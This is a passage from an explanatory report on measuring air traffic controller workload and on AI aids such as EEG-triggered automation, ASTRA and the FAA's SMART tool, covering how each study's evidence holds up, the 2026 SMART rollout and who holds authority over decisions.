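Researchers can also record what controllers do. Time on the radio is easy to measure and usually rises with traffic, but it leaves out thinking and watching, and new equipment can change how it relates to workload. In DLR's trial of single-controller working, datalink cut speaking time by about 90%, which does not mean the work fell by as much.

Clicks and response times are also ambiguous measures of workload. A skilled controller may solve with one instruction a problem that takes a colleague four, and a slow response can mean either that the controller is overloaded or that the task could wait.

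Eye trackers record where a controller looks, for how long, and how wide the pupils are. They can show that a controller never looked at an aircraft, which no questionnaire can, but not that a controller who did look at it understood what it was about to do. Pupils also widen in dim light, so a change in room lighting or screen brightness can look like a change in effort.

### Brain signals that switch aids on

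Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As a task gets harder, slow theta waves at the front of the head typically grow stronger, and alpha waves farther back grow weaker. EEG gives a continuous reading without the controller having to answer questions. Heart rate is easier to record, but it changes with coffee, worry and standing up as well as with traffic.

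In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) used EEG to turn a set of aids on and off. The participants were 12 students finishing three years of controller training at ENAC in Toulouse. Each first worked an easy exercise and a hard one, both three minutes long, from which the software learned how that student's signals differed between the two. It then computed a weighted sum of theta and alpha strength, averaged over the last 30 seconds, and switched the aids on whenever the result passed that student's threshold.

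The display showed only critical alerts, removed aircraft that did not concern the sector, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, and drew a shrinking box around aircraft in a short-term conflict alert. None of these aids proposed a clearance.

The students worked two comparable 15-minute runs, one with the aids available and one without. Each began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones:

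| Measure | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| How often the aids switched on | More often in the hard part than in the easy part | 0.04 |
| EEG workload in the hard part | Lower with the aids | 0.04 |
| Response times over the run | Shorter with the aids | 0.045 |
| NASA-TLX score for the run | Lower with the aids, but not significantly | 0.068 |

These results all point the same way, but most only just reach the usual 5% threshold, and only 12 students took part. The NASA-TLX score covered the whole run, including the easy part in which the aids made no difference, so it may understate any real benefit.

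The experiment cannot show that the brain signal was a useful trigger, because it had no run in which the aids stayed on throughout or came on whenever the sector held more than a set number of aircraft. Removing irrelevant aircraft from the screen may help any controller in heavy traffic, whether or not a brain signal triggers it.

The software distinguished the easy calibration exercise from the hard one with an average accuracy of 75%, give or take 10 points between students, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure comes from each student's own calibration data, so it doesn't measure how accurate the software would be for a new person. It may also be somewhat high. The software divided the signal into two-second pieces, each starting an eighth of a second after the last, so neighbouring pieces were 94% identical. If overlapping pieces ended up in both the training and the test data,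 they would have inflated the measured accuracy.

Overload is rare in ordinary work, so 75% accuracy would produce many false activations. If a controller is overloaded for six minutes in an hour and the software is right 75% of the time in both states, the aids would be on for 4.5 of those six minutes and for 13.5 of the other 54. Averaging over 30 seconds should reduce these errors but slow the response. False activations matter because two of the aids hide information.

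Controllers also talk and move as they work, and muscles produce much stronger electrical signals than the brain does. Aricò and colleagues removed blinks, discarded pieces of signal with sudden jumps or unusually large swings, and used only frequencies up to 30 cycles a second. In *Air Traffic Controller Workload Detection Based on EEG Signals*, Shao, Li and Sun (2024) proposed measures based on gamma waves, which are above that limit, and found them more accurate than the traditional ones. But face and jaw muscles produce signals in the same range, so a gamma measure could partly reflect how much the controller is talking.

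*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio et al., 2019) applies the idea to controllers who have too little to do. It uses EEG and eye tracking to adapt highly automated systems so that the controller stays involved. The Delft trial exposed the danger of losing that involvement when a controller overlooked a conflict among automated aircraft.

### Dynamic density

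A supervisor deciding whether to split a sector needs to know what the workload will be in half an hour. Sensors on the controller cannot measure future workload, so a forecast has to start from the traffic.

In the 1990s NASA researchers developed a score called dynamic density, which adds up several features of the traffic, each with its own weight:

D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The x's might be the number of aircraft, the number changing level, the number of pairs close together and the spread of speeds. To find the weights w, researchers ask controllers to rate many traffic situations and choose the values that bring the scores closest to the ratings, usually by minimising the sum of squared differences.

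Here is an invented example with two sectors of twelve aircraft each:

| Feature | Weight | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Aircraft changing level | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Pairs within 10 miles | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Spread of speeds, in knots | 0.05 | 20 | 60 |
| **Score** | | **18** | **36** |

Sector B scores twice as high as sector A, although a simple count would treat them as equal.

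In 2003 Kopardekar and Magyarits compared several versions of the score with controllers' ratings at American en-route centres. The scores matched the ratings better than aircraft counts did, but left much of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Some of that is unavoidable, because two controllers may rate the same traffic differently and no formula based on traffic alone can match both.

Weights fitted in one sector may not suit another. In a third sector, nine of the twelve aircraft might also be changing level, but on separate climb and descent routes that never cross. The formula would still add 9 points for them, although they would cause the controller little trouble. Ratings from that sector would have produced a smaller weight. Features also tend to rise together, since more aircraft usually means more climbs and more close pairs. It is then impossible to separate their effects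 by fitting, and the resulting weights may predict workload poorly where the features don't rise together.

A provider can refit the weights for each sector, but it then has to collect ratings in each one and collect them again whenever the routes change.

### Learning from split and merged sectors

David Gianazza, a French researcher, found a way to measure workload without asking for ratings. Control centres already record when supervisors merge or split sectors. Gianazza treated a merged sector as a sign of low workload, a sector working on its own as normal workload, and a split sector as too much work for one team. Neural networks then learned to predict these three states from features of the traffic. A search program could use the predictions to look for a good way to combine sectors over the coming hours.

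This gives researchers thousands of hours of labelled traffic without interrupting anyone. The labels also reflect decisions that had consequences, unlike ratings given in a simulator.

Workload labels taken from records of sector splits reflect what the supervisor decided, which isn't always what the controller experienced. A supervisor may split a quiet sector at 6 a.m. because the morning shift has arrived, and the sector is labelled "high". A busy sector may stay whole, and be labelled "normal", because nobody is free to open another position. Many supervisors also decide partly by looking at forecast aircraft counts. A network trained on their decisions may therefore mostly reproduce the counts it was supposed to improve on, and still score well in tests on later records from the same centre.

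Pang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning*, went back to ratings and handled the uncertainty differently, using conformal prediction, which can give a range of workload levels instead of a single one. The width of the range depends on how wrong the model was on earlier examples. A supervisor can act on a range of 5 to 6 out of 7, and can see that a range of 2 to 6 is too wide to be much use. But the ranges are only as reliable as promised if new traffic and new controllers resemble the earlier examples.

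### Predicting the next ten minutes of clearances

Another substitute for workload is the number of clearances the controller is about to give. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (Henderson, Gould and colleagues, 2025), part of Project Bluebird, describes a graph network trained to predict this number for the London Middle sector. The data covered 46,570 flights and 116,614 clearances from the summer of 2019. The network used a snapshot of the traffic to predict how many heading, level and speed instructions each aircraft would get in the next ten minutes.

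The study used about 21,000 snapshots, taken three minutes apart, and held back 1,550 from one week in August for testing. Holding back a whole week is a sound precaution because consecutive snapshots are nearly the same. The network did much better than a rule of thumb based on interviews with controllers. But the test week came from the same sector and the same summer, so the result doesn't show how the network would perform in other sectors or at other times.

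Clearances, like clicks, are an imperfect label. A controller may solve a hard problem with one instruction, and the aircraft that receives an instruction may not be the one causing the difficulty. The researchers tried to correct for the second problem by deleting each aircraft from the snapshot in turn and running the network again. Suppose the network predicts 14 clearances for the whole sector but only 10 without one cruising flight. That flight accounts for four clearances, even if it receives none itself, because other aircraft have to climb around it.

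This score was checked by examining examples, without comparing it with controllers' ratings. It is intended for research, training and airspace design. An instructor, for example, could use it to discuss which aircraft made an exercise hard. An air traffic service provider would need stronger evidence before using it to decide when to open or close sectors.

### Forecasting which pairs will need attention

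The 2026 Bluebird study forecasts farther ahead and counts "relevant" pairs of aircraft instead of clearances. A pair is relevant if the controller will have to separate the two aircraft or at least watch them. In the first stage, a filter identifies relevant pairs, and in the second, a model predicts how many there will be.

The filter came from researchers who had tuned it for a sector near Brussels, using 36 traffic pictures marked by controllers. It treated two aircraft as potentially relevant if the ranges between their current and exit levels overlapped. Most aircraft in London Middle climb or descend through much of the sector, so this rule excluded hardly any.

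The team rebuilt the filter with help from two Swanwick controllers. The new version checks whether two aircraft will come within 15 miles of each other in the next 12 minutes at similar heights, allowing for the range of climb and descent rates in Bluebird's digital twin. It ignores an aircraft that is following another at the same or a lower speed. It also tests what would happen if the controller sent a flight straight to its exit point, since controllers often do.

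The team then tried both filters on 50 new traffic pictures:

| Measure | Brussels filter | London filter |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged aircraft that were relevant | 67% | 84% |
| Relevant aircraft that the filter flagged | 72% | 84% |
| All aircraft classified correctly | 90% | 95% |

Few studies have directly tested a complexity measure from one sector in another. In this test, the unadjusted filter missed more than a quarter of the relevant aircraft. The last row obscures most of this problem because, as with ERAM's conflict probe, it counts every irrelevant aircraft left out as a correct result.

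The comparison is probably biased towards the new filter, though. The controllers corrected a filter's choices rather than marking the pictures from scratch, and if these were the new filter's choices, any they left unchanged counted in its favour. When only one of the two controllers thought an aircraft had "some relevancy", the filter's answer stood. The test used new traffic, but the same controllers had helped to tune the new filter.

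For the second stage, the software has to estimate where each flight will be up to 45 minutes from now. It divides the routes into legs 5 to 10 miles long and treats each arrival time as uncertain, with a standard deviation of five minutes. This uncertainty makes a precise forecast impossible for any single aircraft. If a flight takes one minute to cover a leg and is expected to be halfway along it at 12:30, the chance that it will be on that leg at 12:30 is only 8%.

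The forecast therefore adds up many small probabilities. For every two legs, the software knows from the traffic of 2024 how often two aircraft on them formed a relevant pair. It multiplies this share by the chance that the legs will be occupied, then adds the results for all combinations:

expected pairs = Σ P(leg i occupied) × P(leg j occupied) × (share relevant in the past)

On one day in May 2025, the team made a forecast every minute from 6 a.m. to 4 p.m. and compared the results with the number of pairs the filter later found. The Spearman correlation was 0.68 for forecasts both 30 and 45 minutes ahead. For a forecast of the number of aircraft, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.55. The difference at 45 minutes was 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.21).

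The new method beat a simple count by a useful margin, though the count also did reasonably well. But the prediction target was the filter's own output, and no controller reported being busier when the number of pairs was high. The study therefore shows that the software can predict its own measure of complexity, but doesn't establish that this measure predicts workload. It also covered only one day, which is too little to include a range of weather and seasons.

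The forecast could be too low during storms, just when the supervisor most needs a warning. If the software's data contain no case of aircraft on two particular legs at the same time, it treats those aircraft as not interacting, and such unfamiliar combinations become common when pilots are avoiding storms. Henderson and colleagues want to test the method in other sectors and with supervisors, who would have to find it useful in deciding when to split a sector.

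### ASTRA: thinning out traffic an hour ahead

ASTRA, a SESAR project involving the University of Malta and the Swiss provider Skyguide, forecasts complex traffic and proposes ways to resolve it. Its users are flow managers, who balance traffic between sectors and don't talk to pilots. According to *AI-Enabled Tactical FMP Hotspot Prediction and Resolution (ASTRA)* (2025), the best existing tools give some centres about 20 minutes' notice of complex traffic, and ASTRA aims to give them an hour.

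Earlier notice allows gentler changes, as it does in metering. But an aircraft an hour away is likely to be in another sector, or even another country, and a controller there has to give the instruction.

CORDIS's *AI-enabled tactical FMP hotspot prediction and resolution* describes software that predicts every flight's path for the next hour and groups aircraft that will form a complex cluster, or hotspot. It scores each cluster on several measures, converts the scores to percentages and combines them. A reinforcement learning agent then chooses an aircraft and a change of route, level or speed. The flow manager sees a ranked list of options and can simulate each one before selecting one.

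De Bortoli, Koopman and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning framework for predicting and resolving complex tactical air traffic*, trained four such agents on thousands of hotspots from past traffic. One could change only speed, one only level and one only route, while the fourth could change all three. The fourth resolved the largest share of hotspots, but the level-only agent performed best overall. Performance on some measures fell as the hotspots became more complex.

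*Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* (Gauci, Koopman and colleagues, January 2026) reports trials in which flow managers, controllers and supervisors worked together in real-time simulations. The project had planned to compare runs with and without the tool. ASTRA's proposals reduced controllers' workload, increased capacity and safety, and in most cases reduced fuel burn. Participants liked the concept and the display, but wanted better integration with their other tools, smoother coordination and more realistic scenarios.

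The public summary of the trial doesn't report the number of participants or the size of any of these effects, so it supports the idea but doesn't show how much a provider would gain. The request for more realistic scenarios also matters, because simulated flights that keep too closely to their plans make an hour-long forecast look easier than it is. The project aimed only for technology readiness level 2, an early stage of research.

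Experts who reviewed the concept beforehand had raised the more basic difficulty that moving aircraft out of one hotspot may create another, in the same sector or a neighboring one. They called this the domino effect and wanted the software to check for it. They also expected extra coordination between flow managers and controllers, so some of the work would move to other staff.

In live use, a successful forecast would also be hard to verify. If the flow manager changes the level of three flights and the hotspot never appears, either the intervention worked or the forecast was wrong and the flights changed level unnecessarily. Running the tool in shadow mode first would show how often its predicted hotspots appear when nobody acts on the forecast. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, flow managers and supervisors told the project that they did not want a black box. They asked for the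 reason behind each proposal and its expected effect, which ASTRA's display is meant to show by breaking down the complexity score.

### The time that advice takes

A workload forecast could also help determine when an aid offers advice. Offering more help when the controller is busiest has a drawback, because that is when the controller has the least time to read it.

The conflict tool that Chen and colleagues designed treats the controller's time as a limited resource. In their model, each advisory needs one period for the controller to review it and two more for radio calls, one to turn the aircraft and one to send it back towards its exit. These periods may not overlap with one another or with the controller's existing work. If the review takes 15 seconds and each call takes 10, an advisory would use 35 seconds, and 30 advisories in an hour would use 17.5 minutes. The software proposes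 a turn only if it can schedule all three periods before it is too late.

The tool withholds advice that would expire before the controller could use it. When the controller's time is full, it therefore offers no advice, even though a conflict may remain. The model also counts only time spent deciding and talking, so the software classes a controller who is silently watching a climb as free. An advisory at that moment may distract the controller from something more important.

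The aids in the Toulouse experiment suggest a different approach for heavy traffic. They made existing information easier to find and gave the controller no new proposals to assess. An aid that gives advice before the peak would also spare the controller from assessing proposals during it, if the forecast is good enough.

### Who sees the record

The students in Toulouse were volunteers, and Aricò and colleagues released only combined data. But a provider that used EEG every day would hold a minute-by-minute record of each employee's brain activity. Controllers have good reasons to object to that, even if they find the aids useful.

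Controllers need a medical certificate to work, and a change over the years in the signals used to measure their workload might raise questions about their health. After a loss of separation, an investigator or a lawyer might want the record to see whether the controller was overloaded or inattentive. Managers could compare controllers and give harder shifts to those whose readings stay low. Because the workload estimates are around 75% accurate, some of these judgements would be wrong, and the controller would have no easy way to prove it.

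A provider could reduce the danger by processing the signals at the controller's desk, keeping nothing afterwards and sending no readings to managers. But it would then lack the data to check whether the system works. Controllers would also have to trust that the rules won't change after an accident.

Forecasts based on traffic avoid most of this because they describe the sector and need no sensors on the controller. But a model that predicts how many clearances a situation needs can still show that one controller regularly gives twice as many as predicted. An instructor might use that comparison to help a trainee, or a manager might use it to rank staff.

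## The FAA's SMART system in 2026

In September 2026 the FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) on real flights. Its purpose is similar to that of ASTRA, which has so far been tried only in simulations. SMART predicts where traffic will exceed the airspace's capacity and recommends new routes or times for some flights. It is a flow management tool and does not separate aircraft or suggest clearances to the tactical controller.

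SMART is still a good test case for how an AI adviser enters operations. It went from contract to nationwide use in less than five months, whereas NATS introduced iFACTS more than two years late and the FAA's approach-spacing tool TSAS never reached controllers.

### From three bidders to 22 centres

In April 2026 The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence were competing to build the software, and that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford was personally leading the project. In *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future*, Daleo quotes a Thales director who described forecasts of weather and traffic from six months to a few hours ahead.

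The FAA chose Air Space Intelligence on 22 June. The 12-year contract is worth $875 million, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). That price covers both SMART and Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), though some news reports give it as the price of SMART alone. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes FMDS as the new technological backbone of the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which balances traffic against capacity nationwide. SMART is an enhancement within FMDS, and the announcement gives no separate price for it.

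That month an FAA adviser said the first demonstration would cover en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above (Daleo, *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*). Airlines were confused for weeks about what the agency intended. Politico's *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool* (2026) describes the FAA's eventual plan as a more modest rollout. The rollout began on 21 September with flights at the three main Washington-area airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. In October the FAA added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions (Hurt, *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026). On 10 November it extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres.

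SMART's national extension came much sooner than outsiders expected. At the launch, *Panic as Trump admin rolls out ‘actually insane’ flight tool* (Willis, 2026) gave 2028 as the date for nationwide use. Members of Congress understood that a 90-day evaluation, lasting until 20 December, would come first, but the extension came after 50 days. The FAA may be continuing the evaluation while it expands SMART, but it does not appear to have published any results or the standard SMART had to meet.

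### Who handles a recommendation

Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, and Ryan describe the path from the software to the facilities, and Hurt adds the airlines' part:

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Software | Combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to show where demand could exceed capacity |
| FAA specialists in Washington | Review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre |
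| Command centre | Passes recommendations to the facilities responsible for the airspace |
| Local facility managers | Decide whether to act on them |
| Airline | Accepts or declines the new route |
| Tactical controller | Keeps the aircraft separated, whatever route it flies |

Four groups of people can therefore stop a recommendation before it changes a flight, and they have more time to do so than the 15 seconds MUFASA's controllers had.

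The protection this gives depends on whether the reviewers can notice different mistakes. A local manager may know that a sector on the new route is already struggling, and refuse. But a manager who is told that another sector will be overloaded at four o'clock can't easily check this without a separate forecast. As an invented example, suppose each of the four groups catches half of the bad recommendations. One in 16 gets through if the groups catch errors independently, but half get through if they all rely on the same forecast and can spot only the same errors.

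Accounts differ on who decides locally whether to accept a reroute. Hurt writes that local controllers can choose to accept one, while the FAA said in its November statement that local management decides. In the FAA's account, the tactical controller has no part in the decision and only receives different traffic.

That traffic may be easier or harder to handle. If the airline changes the route before take-off, the en-route controller does not have to make an extra radio call. But a flight that avoids one sector has to cross another, the domino effect that experts raised about ASTRA.

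### "Two hours before the conflict"

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had described something closer to a controller's tool. According to The Air Current, he said at an event on 17 April that "a controller will get a notice" that slightly changing one aircraft's path could remove a conflict an hour and a half or two hours ahead. He contrasted this with seeing the problem 15 minutes ahead.

Taken literally, this would be a conflict probe with a look-ahead time six times as long as URET's. An aircraft flying 10 knots slower than predicted is 20 nautical miles behind its predicted position after two hours. One that takes off ten minutes late and cruises at 480 knots is 80 miles behind. No software could reliably predict two hours ahead whether an aircraft will pass within 5 miles of another.

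Predicting congestion is more realistic, because errors for individual flights partly cancel out. Suppose 30 flights each have a 60% chance of being in a sector at 3 p.m., and the sector's limit is 20 aircraft. The expected number is 18, but there is an 18% chance of more than 20. Rerouting any four of the flights reduces that chance to 2%, and the planner doesn't need to know which aircraft would have come into conflict.

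The calculation assumes that the flights' delays are unrelated. A storm can delay or divert many of them together, so the real number may be much farther from 18. SMART's forecasts will be hardest to get right during storms, when the FAA most wants them.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "conflict". To a controller, it means a predicted breach of the separation minimum. In the June announcement, Bedford used "scheduling conflicts" to mean flights whose planned times and routes put too much demand on the same airspace or airport. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, also says the system will identify potential conflicts, but calls it a "planning layer" and leaves separation to controllers. By the launch, Duffy was also describing it more modestly: "This tool won't manage airspace" (quoted in Wilkinson, 2026, *House Democrats push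 FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*).

### What the 180 reroutes show

When the FAA announced the national extension, it said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The savings total 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons over 50 days. SMART helped reroute fewer than four flights a day, while Reagan National alone sometimes handles 80 take-offs and landings in an hour.

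The two averages are reasonably consistent. Eighty gallons of jet fuel weigh about 240 kilograms, so the flights saved about 24 kilograms a minute. A typical single-aisle jet burns perhaps 40 kilograms a minute in cruise, but regional jets burn less.

However, the FAA's published figures have no stated baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flight normally takes 100 minutes and storms are forecast on its route. The existing system would send it on a 125-minute detour, and SMART finds a way through that takes 115. The saving depends on the alternative:

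| Alternative | Time with the alternative | Effect of using SMART's route |
|---|---|---|
| The longer detour | 125 minutes | Saves 10 minutes |
| Waiting 20 minutes at the gate, then flying the normal route | 120 minutes | Saves 5 minutes |
| The normal route, if the storms miss it | 100 minutes | Costs 15 minutes |

The FAA's chief technology officer, Rebecca Guy, told Hurt that the older system often ruled out airspace that better weather information shows flights can use. Her remark suggests a comparison with the longer planned detour, which isn't always the route an aircraft would have flown, because controllers often give shortcuts once a flight is airborne.

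The figures also cover only the flights that changed route. If some of those flights filled a neighbouring sector and delayed other aircraft, the calculation should include those delays.

The FAA could run a fair test without much difficulty by carrying out a random half of the recommendations that everyone had approved and comparing those flights with the rest. If flight times varied around their plans with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, a test of even 180 flights, divided equally, would measure the average saving to within about 4 minutes either way, which is enough to confirm a saving of 10 minutes. Measuring delays to other flights would need a larger study, perhaps one that used SMART on some days and not on others.

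None of the reported results measure workload or safety. A flight can arrive ten minutes sooner by crossing a sector where the controller is already busy. To show that SMART helps controllers, the FAA would need to compare how often sectors exceeded their limits with and without it, and preferably how controllers rated their workload. Losses of separation are too rare for 50 days of limited use to reveal much about safety.

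### Atlanta's 50 out of 58

The most detailed figures come from Delta Air Lines and concern Atlanta. The airline told Hurt that 29 of its flights there accepted SMART's reroutes around weather on 4 November. It also said that Atlanta-area FAA facilities had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations (86%).

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the national total. Pope places all 180 reroutes in the Washington area, but Hurt reports slightly more than 200 nationally. If the 180 did include Atlanta, one airline in one city accounted for a sixth of them in one day. Either way, SMART seems to have been used heavily on a few bad-weather days and very little on most others. This is at least better than what happened with arrival metering, which facilities tended to switch off in storms.

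The managers in Atlanta accepted 86% of the recommendations they saw, whereas MUFASA's controllers accepted 75% of the replays of their own solutions. But the managers saw only recommendations that FAA specialists had already reviewed. If the specialists had discarded half of the software's suggestions, for example, the acceptance rate for all its suggestions would be 43%. Managers can also accept a reroute that turns out to be unnecessary, and nobody will know unless the FAA checks afterwards.

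### Questions from Congress

In a letter on 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked Duffy and Bedford to pause SMART until the FAA had answered questions about safety testing, training and oversight. According to Wilkinson, they wrote that several sources had told them frontline staff heard about the launch only days before, or not at all. The lawmakers wanted to know what the 90-day evaluation would measure and what result would justify expanding SMART nationwide. They also asked whether the FAA had completed its normal safety risk assessment, and whether controllers could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it.

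One of their questions concerned a White House rule that treats AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact". Such systems need testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and adequate training for operators. SMART would still need testing even if the FAA argued that it only plans traffic and so falls outside the rule, because a planning error could send too many aircraft into a sector.

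Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review the FAA's safety work, performance measures and deployment strategy for SMART. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*, quotes their worry that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is mainly a problem of generative models such as chatbots, and the FAA does not appear to have said publicly what kinds of model SMART uses, though Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". A purely statistical forecast would not invent events such as a runway closure, but it could still be wrong, for example about a storm.

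The FAA's November announcement of the national extension did not address the questions about testing and training. Twenty-four House Democrats led by Rick Larsen wrote on 24 November that they had still received no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated the system. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that they also raised possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace, and asked for a reply by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. As of early December, there is no sign of a published reply or a completed GAO review.

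The critics in Congress are mostly or entirely Democrats, and SMART is a signature programme of a Republican administration, so politics probably plays some part. Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, called for an immediate suspension on the day of the launch. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with Bedford then eased some of his worries. Beyer still co-led the October letter. Whatever the critics' motives, any safety reviewer would ask the same questions. The FAA usually answers that humans make the decisions, which addresses SMART's authority but not whether its forecasts are accurate.

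### Controllers, airlines and the company

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, at first supported using the software for planning. It later said it had taken no part in designing or testing it. These positions are compatible, since a union can welcome better planning and still object to having had no chance to find the problems. By contrast, the union was a partner in NASA's departure trial at Charlotte. Hurt reports that some labour unions also want assurances that modernisation will not reduce jobs.

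Airlines have been more positive, at least in public. They have good reason to like SMART, because it saves them fuel and lets them decline its suggestions. In June the head of their trade association, Airlines for America, called SMART "an encouraging step forward" and said airlines were coordinating closely with the FAA. In November, after the confusion in September, Delta's chief executive said early indications showed "massive potential".

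Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, described the software as commercially proven because major airlines already use it. Their use is some evidence that it works reliably, but does not establish that it will succeed at the FAA's task. An airline uses such software to find good routes for its own flights, while the FAA has to consider how all the reroutes together will affect each sector.

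Critics told NPR that SMART won't solve the bigger problems in air traffic control (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). SMART's data includes staffing, so it can help route flights around a short-staffed sector, but it can't solve the shortage of certified controllers, whom the FAA still has to train.

### The ground stop in November

On 13 November, three days after the national extension, the FAA stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. Airlines cancelled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. Associated Press' *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) reported that officials blamed a telecommunications failure and found no link with SMART. The FAA explained that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

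This is plausible, because people at the command centre and the facilities pass on its recommendations. The same separation should limit the harm if SMART stops working. Controllers would lose some help with planning but still have their radar, radios and flight plans.

FMDS needs a stronger safeguard because, once the command centre relies on it, a failure could leave the FAA without its main means of matching traffic to capacity across the country. Larsen's group asked what backup would keep air traffic control reliable during a SMART outage, and the FAA will have to answer the same question for FMDS.

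## How much authority the aids are given

SMART's output passes through several groups of people before it affects a flight. With the other aids in daily use, a person also gives the instruction to the aircraft. The table compares these aids and includes TCAS, the on-board collision avoidance system, in the last row.

| Aid | Detects the problem | Proposes a solution | Decides | Sends the clearance | Answers for separation | Status |
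|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URET, iFACTS, ERATO | Software and controller | Controller | Controller | Controller | Controller | In service |
| TBFM, arrival managers, Intelligent Approach | Software | Software (order, times or gaps) | Controller | Controller | Controller | In service |
| NASA's Autoresolver, automatic mode | Software | Software | Software | Software | Not settled | Research |
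| MAHALO, JARVIS | Software | Software | Controller | Controller, or software after approval | Controller | Simulator trials |
| AWARE, execution mode | Software | Software | Software, after telling the controller | Software | Controller | Research |
| Reinforcement learning agents, Bluebird's agents | Software | Software | Software | Software | Nobody, as the traffic is simulated | Research |
| ARGOS and DIRC, for the flights they control | Software | Software | Software | Software | Not settled | Prototypes |
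| ASTRA | Software | Software | Flow manager | Controller | Controller | Simulator trials |
| SMART | Software | Software and FAA specialists | Local managers and the airline | Controller, if the flight is airborne | Controller | In service |
| TCAS | Aircraft equipment | Aircraft equipment | Pilots, who must normally comply | None needed | Not the controller, during the manoeuvre | In service |

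Every ground system that chooses clearances itself is still in research. One reason is that a wrong clearance from a system such as ARGOS could create a conflict, whereas if a conflict probe misses a conflict, the controller may still see it.

Intelligent Approach has more authority than its row in the table shows. The controller chooses the headings and speeds, but the software calculates how close two aircraft may fly in that day's wind, and the controller can't check that calculation while guiding an aircraft towards the marker.

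In AWARE's execution mode, the software has the authority to carry out the manoeuvre, but the controller is responsible for it. TCAS has the most authority of the aids, and under the rules the controller is not responsible while a crew follows its instructions.

### Who is responsible for separation

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German federal investigation of the 2002 Überlingen collision, quotes the procedures of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, at the time. They required controllers to separate aircraft with TCAS exactly as they would those without it, so controllers could not leave aircraft close together and rely on TCAS to keep them apart.

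Once a crew left its clearance to follow a TCAS instruction, the controller was no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from any others directly affected by the manoeuvre. After the pilot reported the manoeuvre, the controller could pass on information about other traffic but was not to change the aircraft's path. The controller became responsible again after acknowledging that the aircraft was back on its clearance, or when the crew accepted a new clearance.

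A controller who accepts a conflict tool's advice gets no such release. Under the FAA's controller handbook, US controllers are to "give first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts". NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) quotes this instruction in her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

According to the NTSB, the handbook makes issuing a safety alert a first priority once the controller "observes and recognizes" that aircraft are dangerously close. Workload, traffic, radar quality and the time available all affect whether it is reasonable to expect a controller to notice the danger. A better conflict display could therefore expose a controller to more blame, because it is harder to argue that nobody could have seen a danger marked on the screen.

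### How a provider gets a change approved

In the EU, Regulation 2017/373 puts most of the duties on the air navigation service provider. It treats people, procedures and equipment as one "functional system". To change any part of this system, a provider must notify its supervising authority, assess the safety of the change, and give evidence that the service will be safe enough afterwards and will stay so. The authority decides, based on the risk, whether to review the assessment. If it does, the provider needs its approval before putting the change into service. A new conflict tool therefore has to go through this process together with the training and procedures controllers need to use it.

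Hendrickx says Maastricht intended to take ARGOS through the existing certification process. Hand-written rules suit that process better than a learned model. The EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA (2026), points out that a learned model's behaviour depends on its training data, so the provider also has to show that the data represent the traffic the model will be used on. EASA wants monitoring to continue after the system enters service, in case the traffic changes or performance declines.

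The FAA both runs American air traffic control and regulates it. The NTSB found shortcomings in how the FAA assessed and managed risk before the 2025 collision, including a failure to analyse safety data proactively. This finding gives some weight to the lawmakers' questions about whether the FAA completed its normal safety assessment of SMART.

The EU's AI Act affects these tools mainly through aviation law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, and that a 2026 amendment extended this duty to more of those rules. EASA has proposed corresponding detailed specifications.

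### The Master Plan's levels

The 2025 European ATM Master Plan, which sets the direction for SESAR's research, expects the machine's authority to grow in steps. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *A.3. Automation roadmap*, part of the plan, describes four roles for the controller:

| Level | Controller's role | Division of work | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enhanced decision-maker | Software shows the feasible options and the controller makes every decision | None given |
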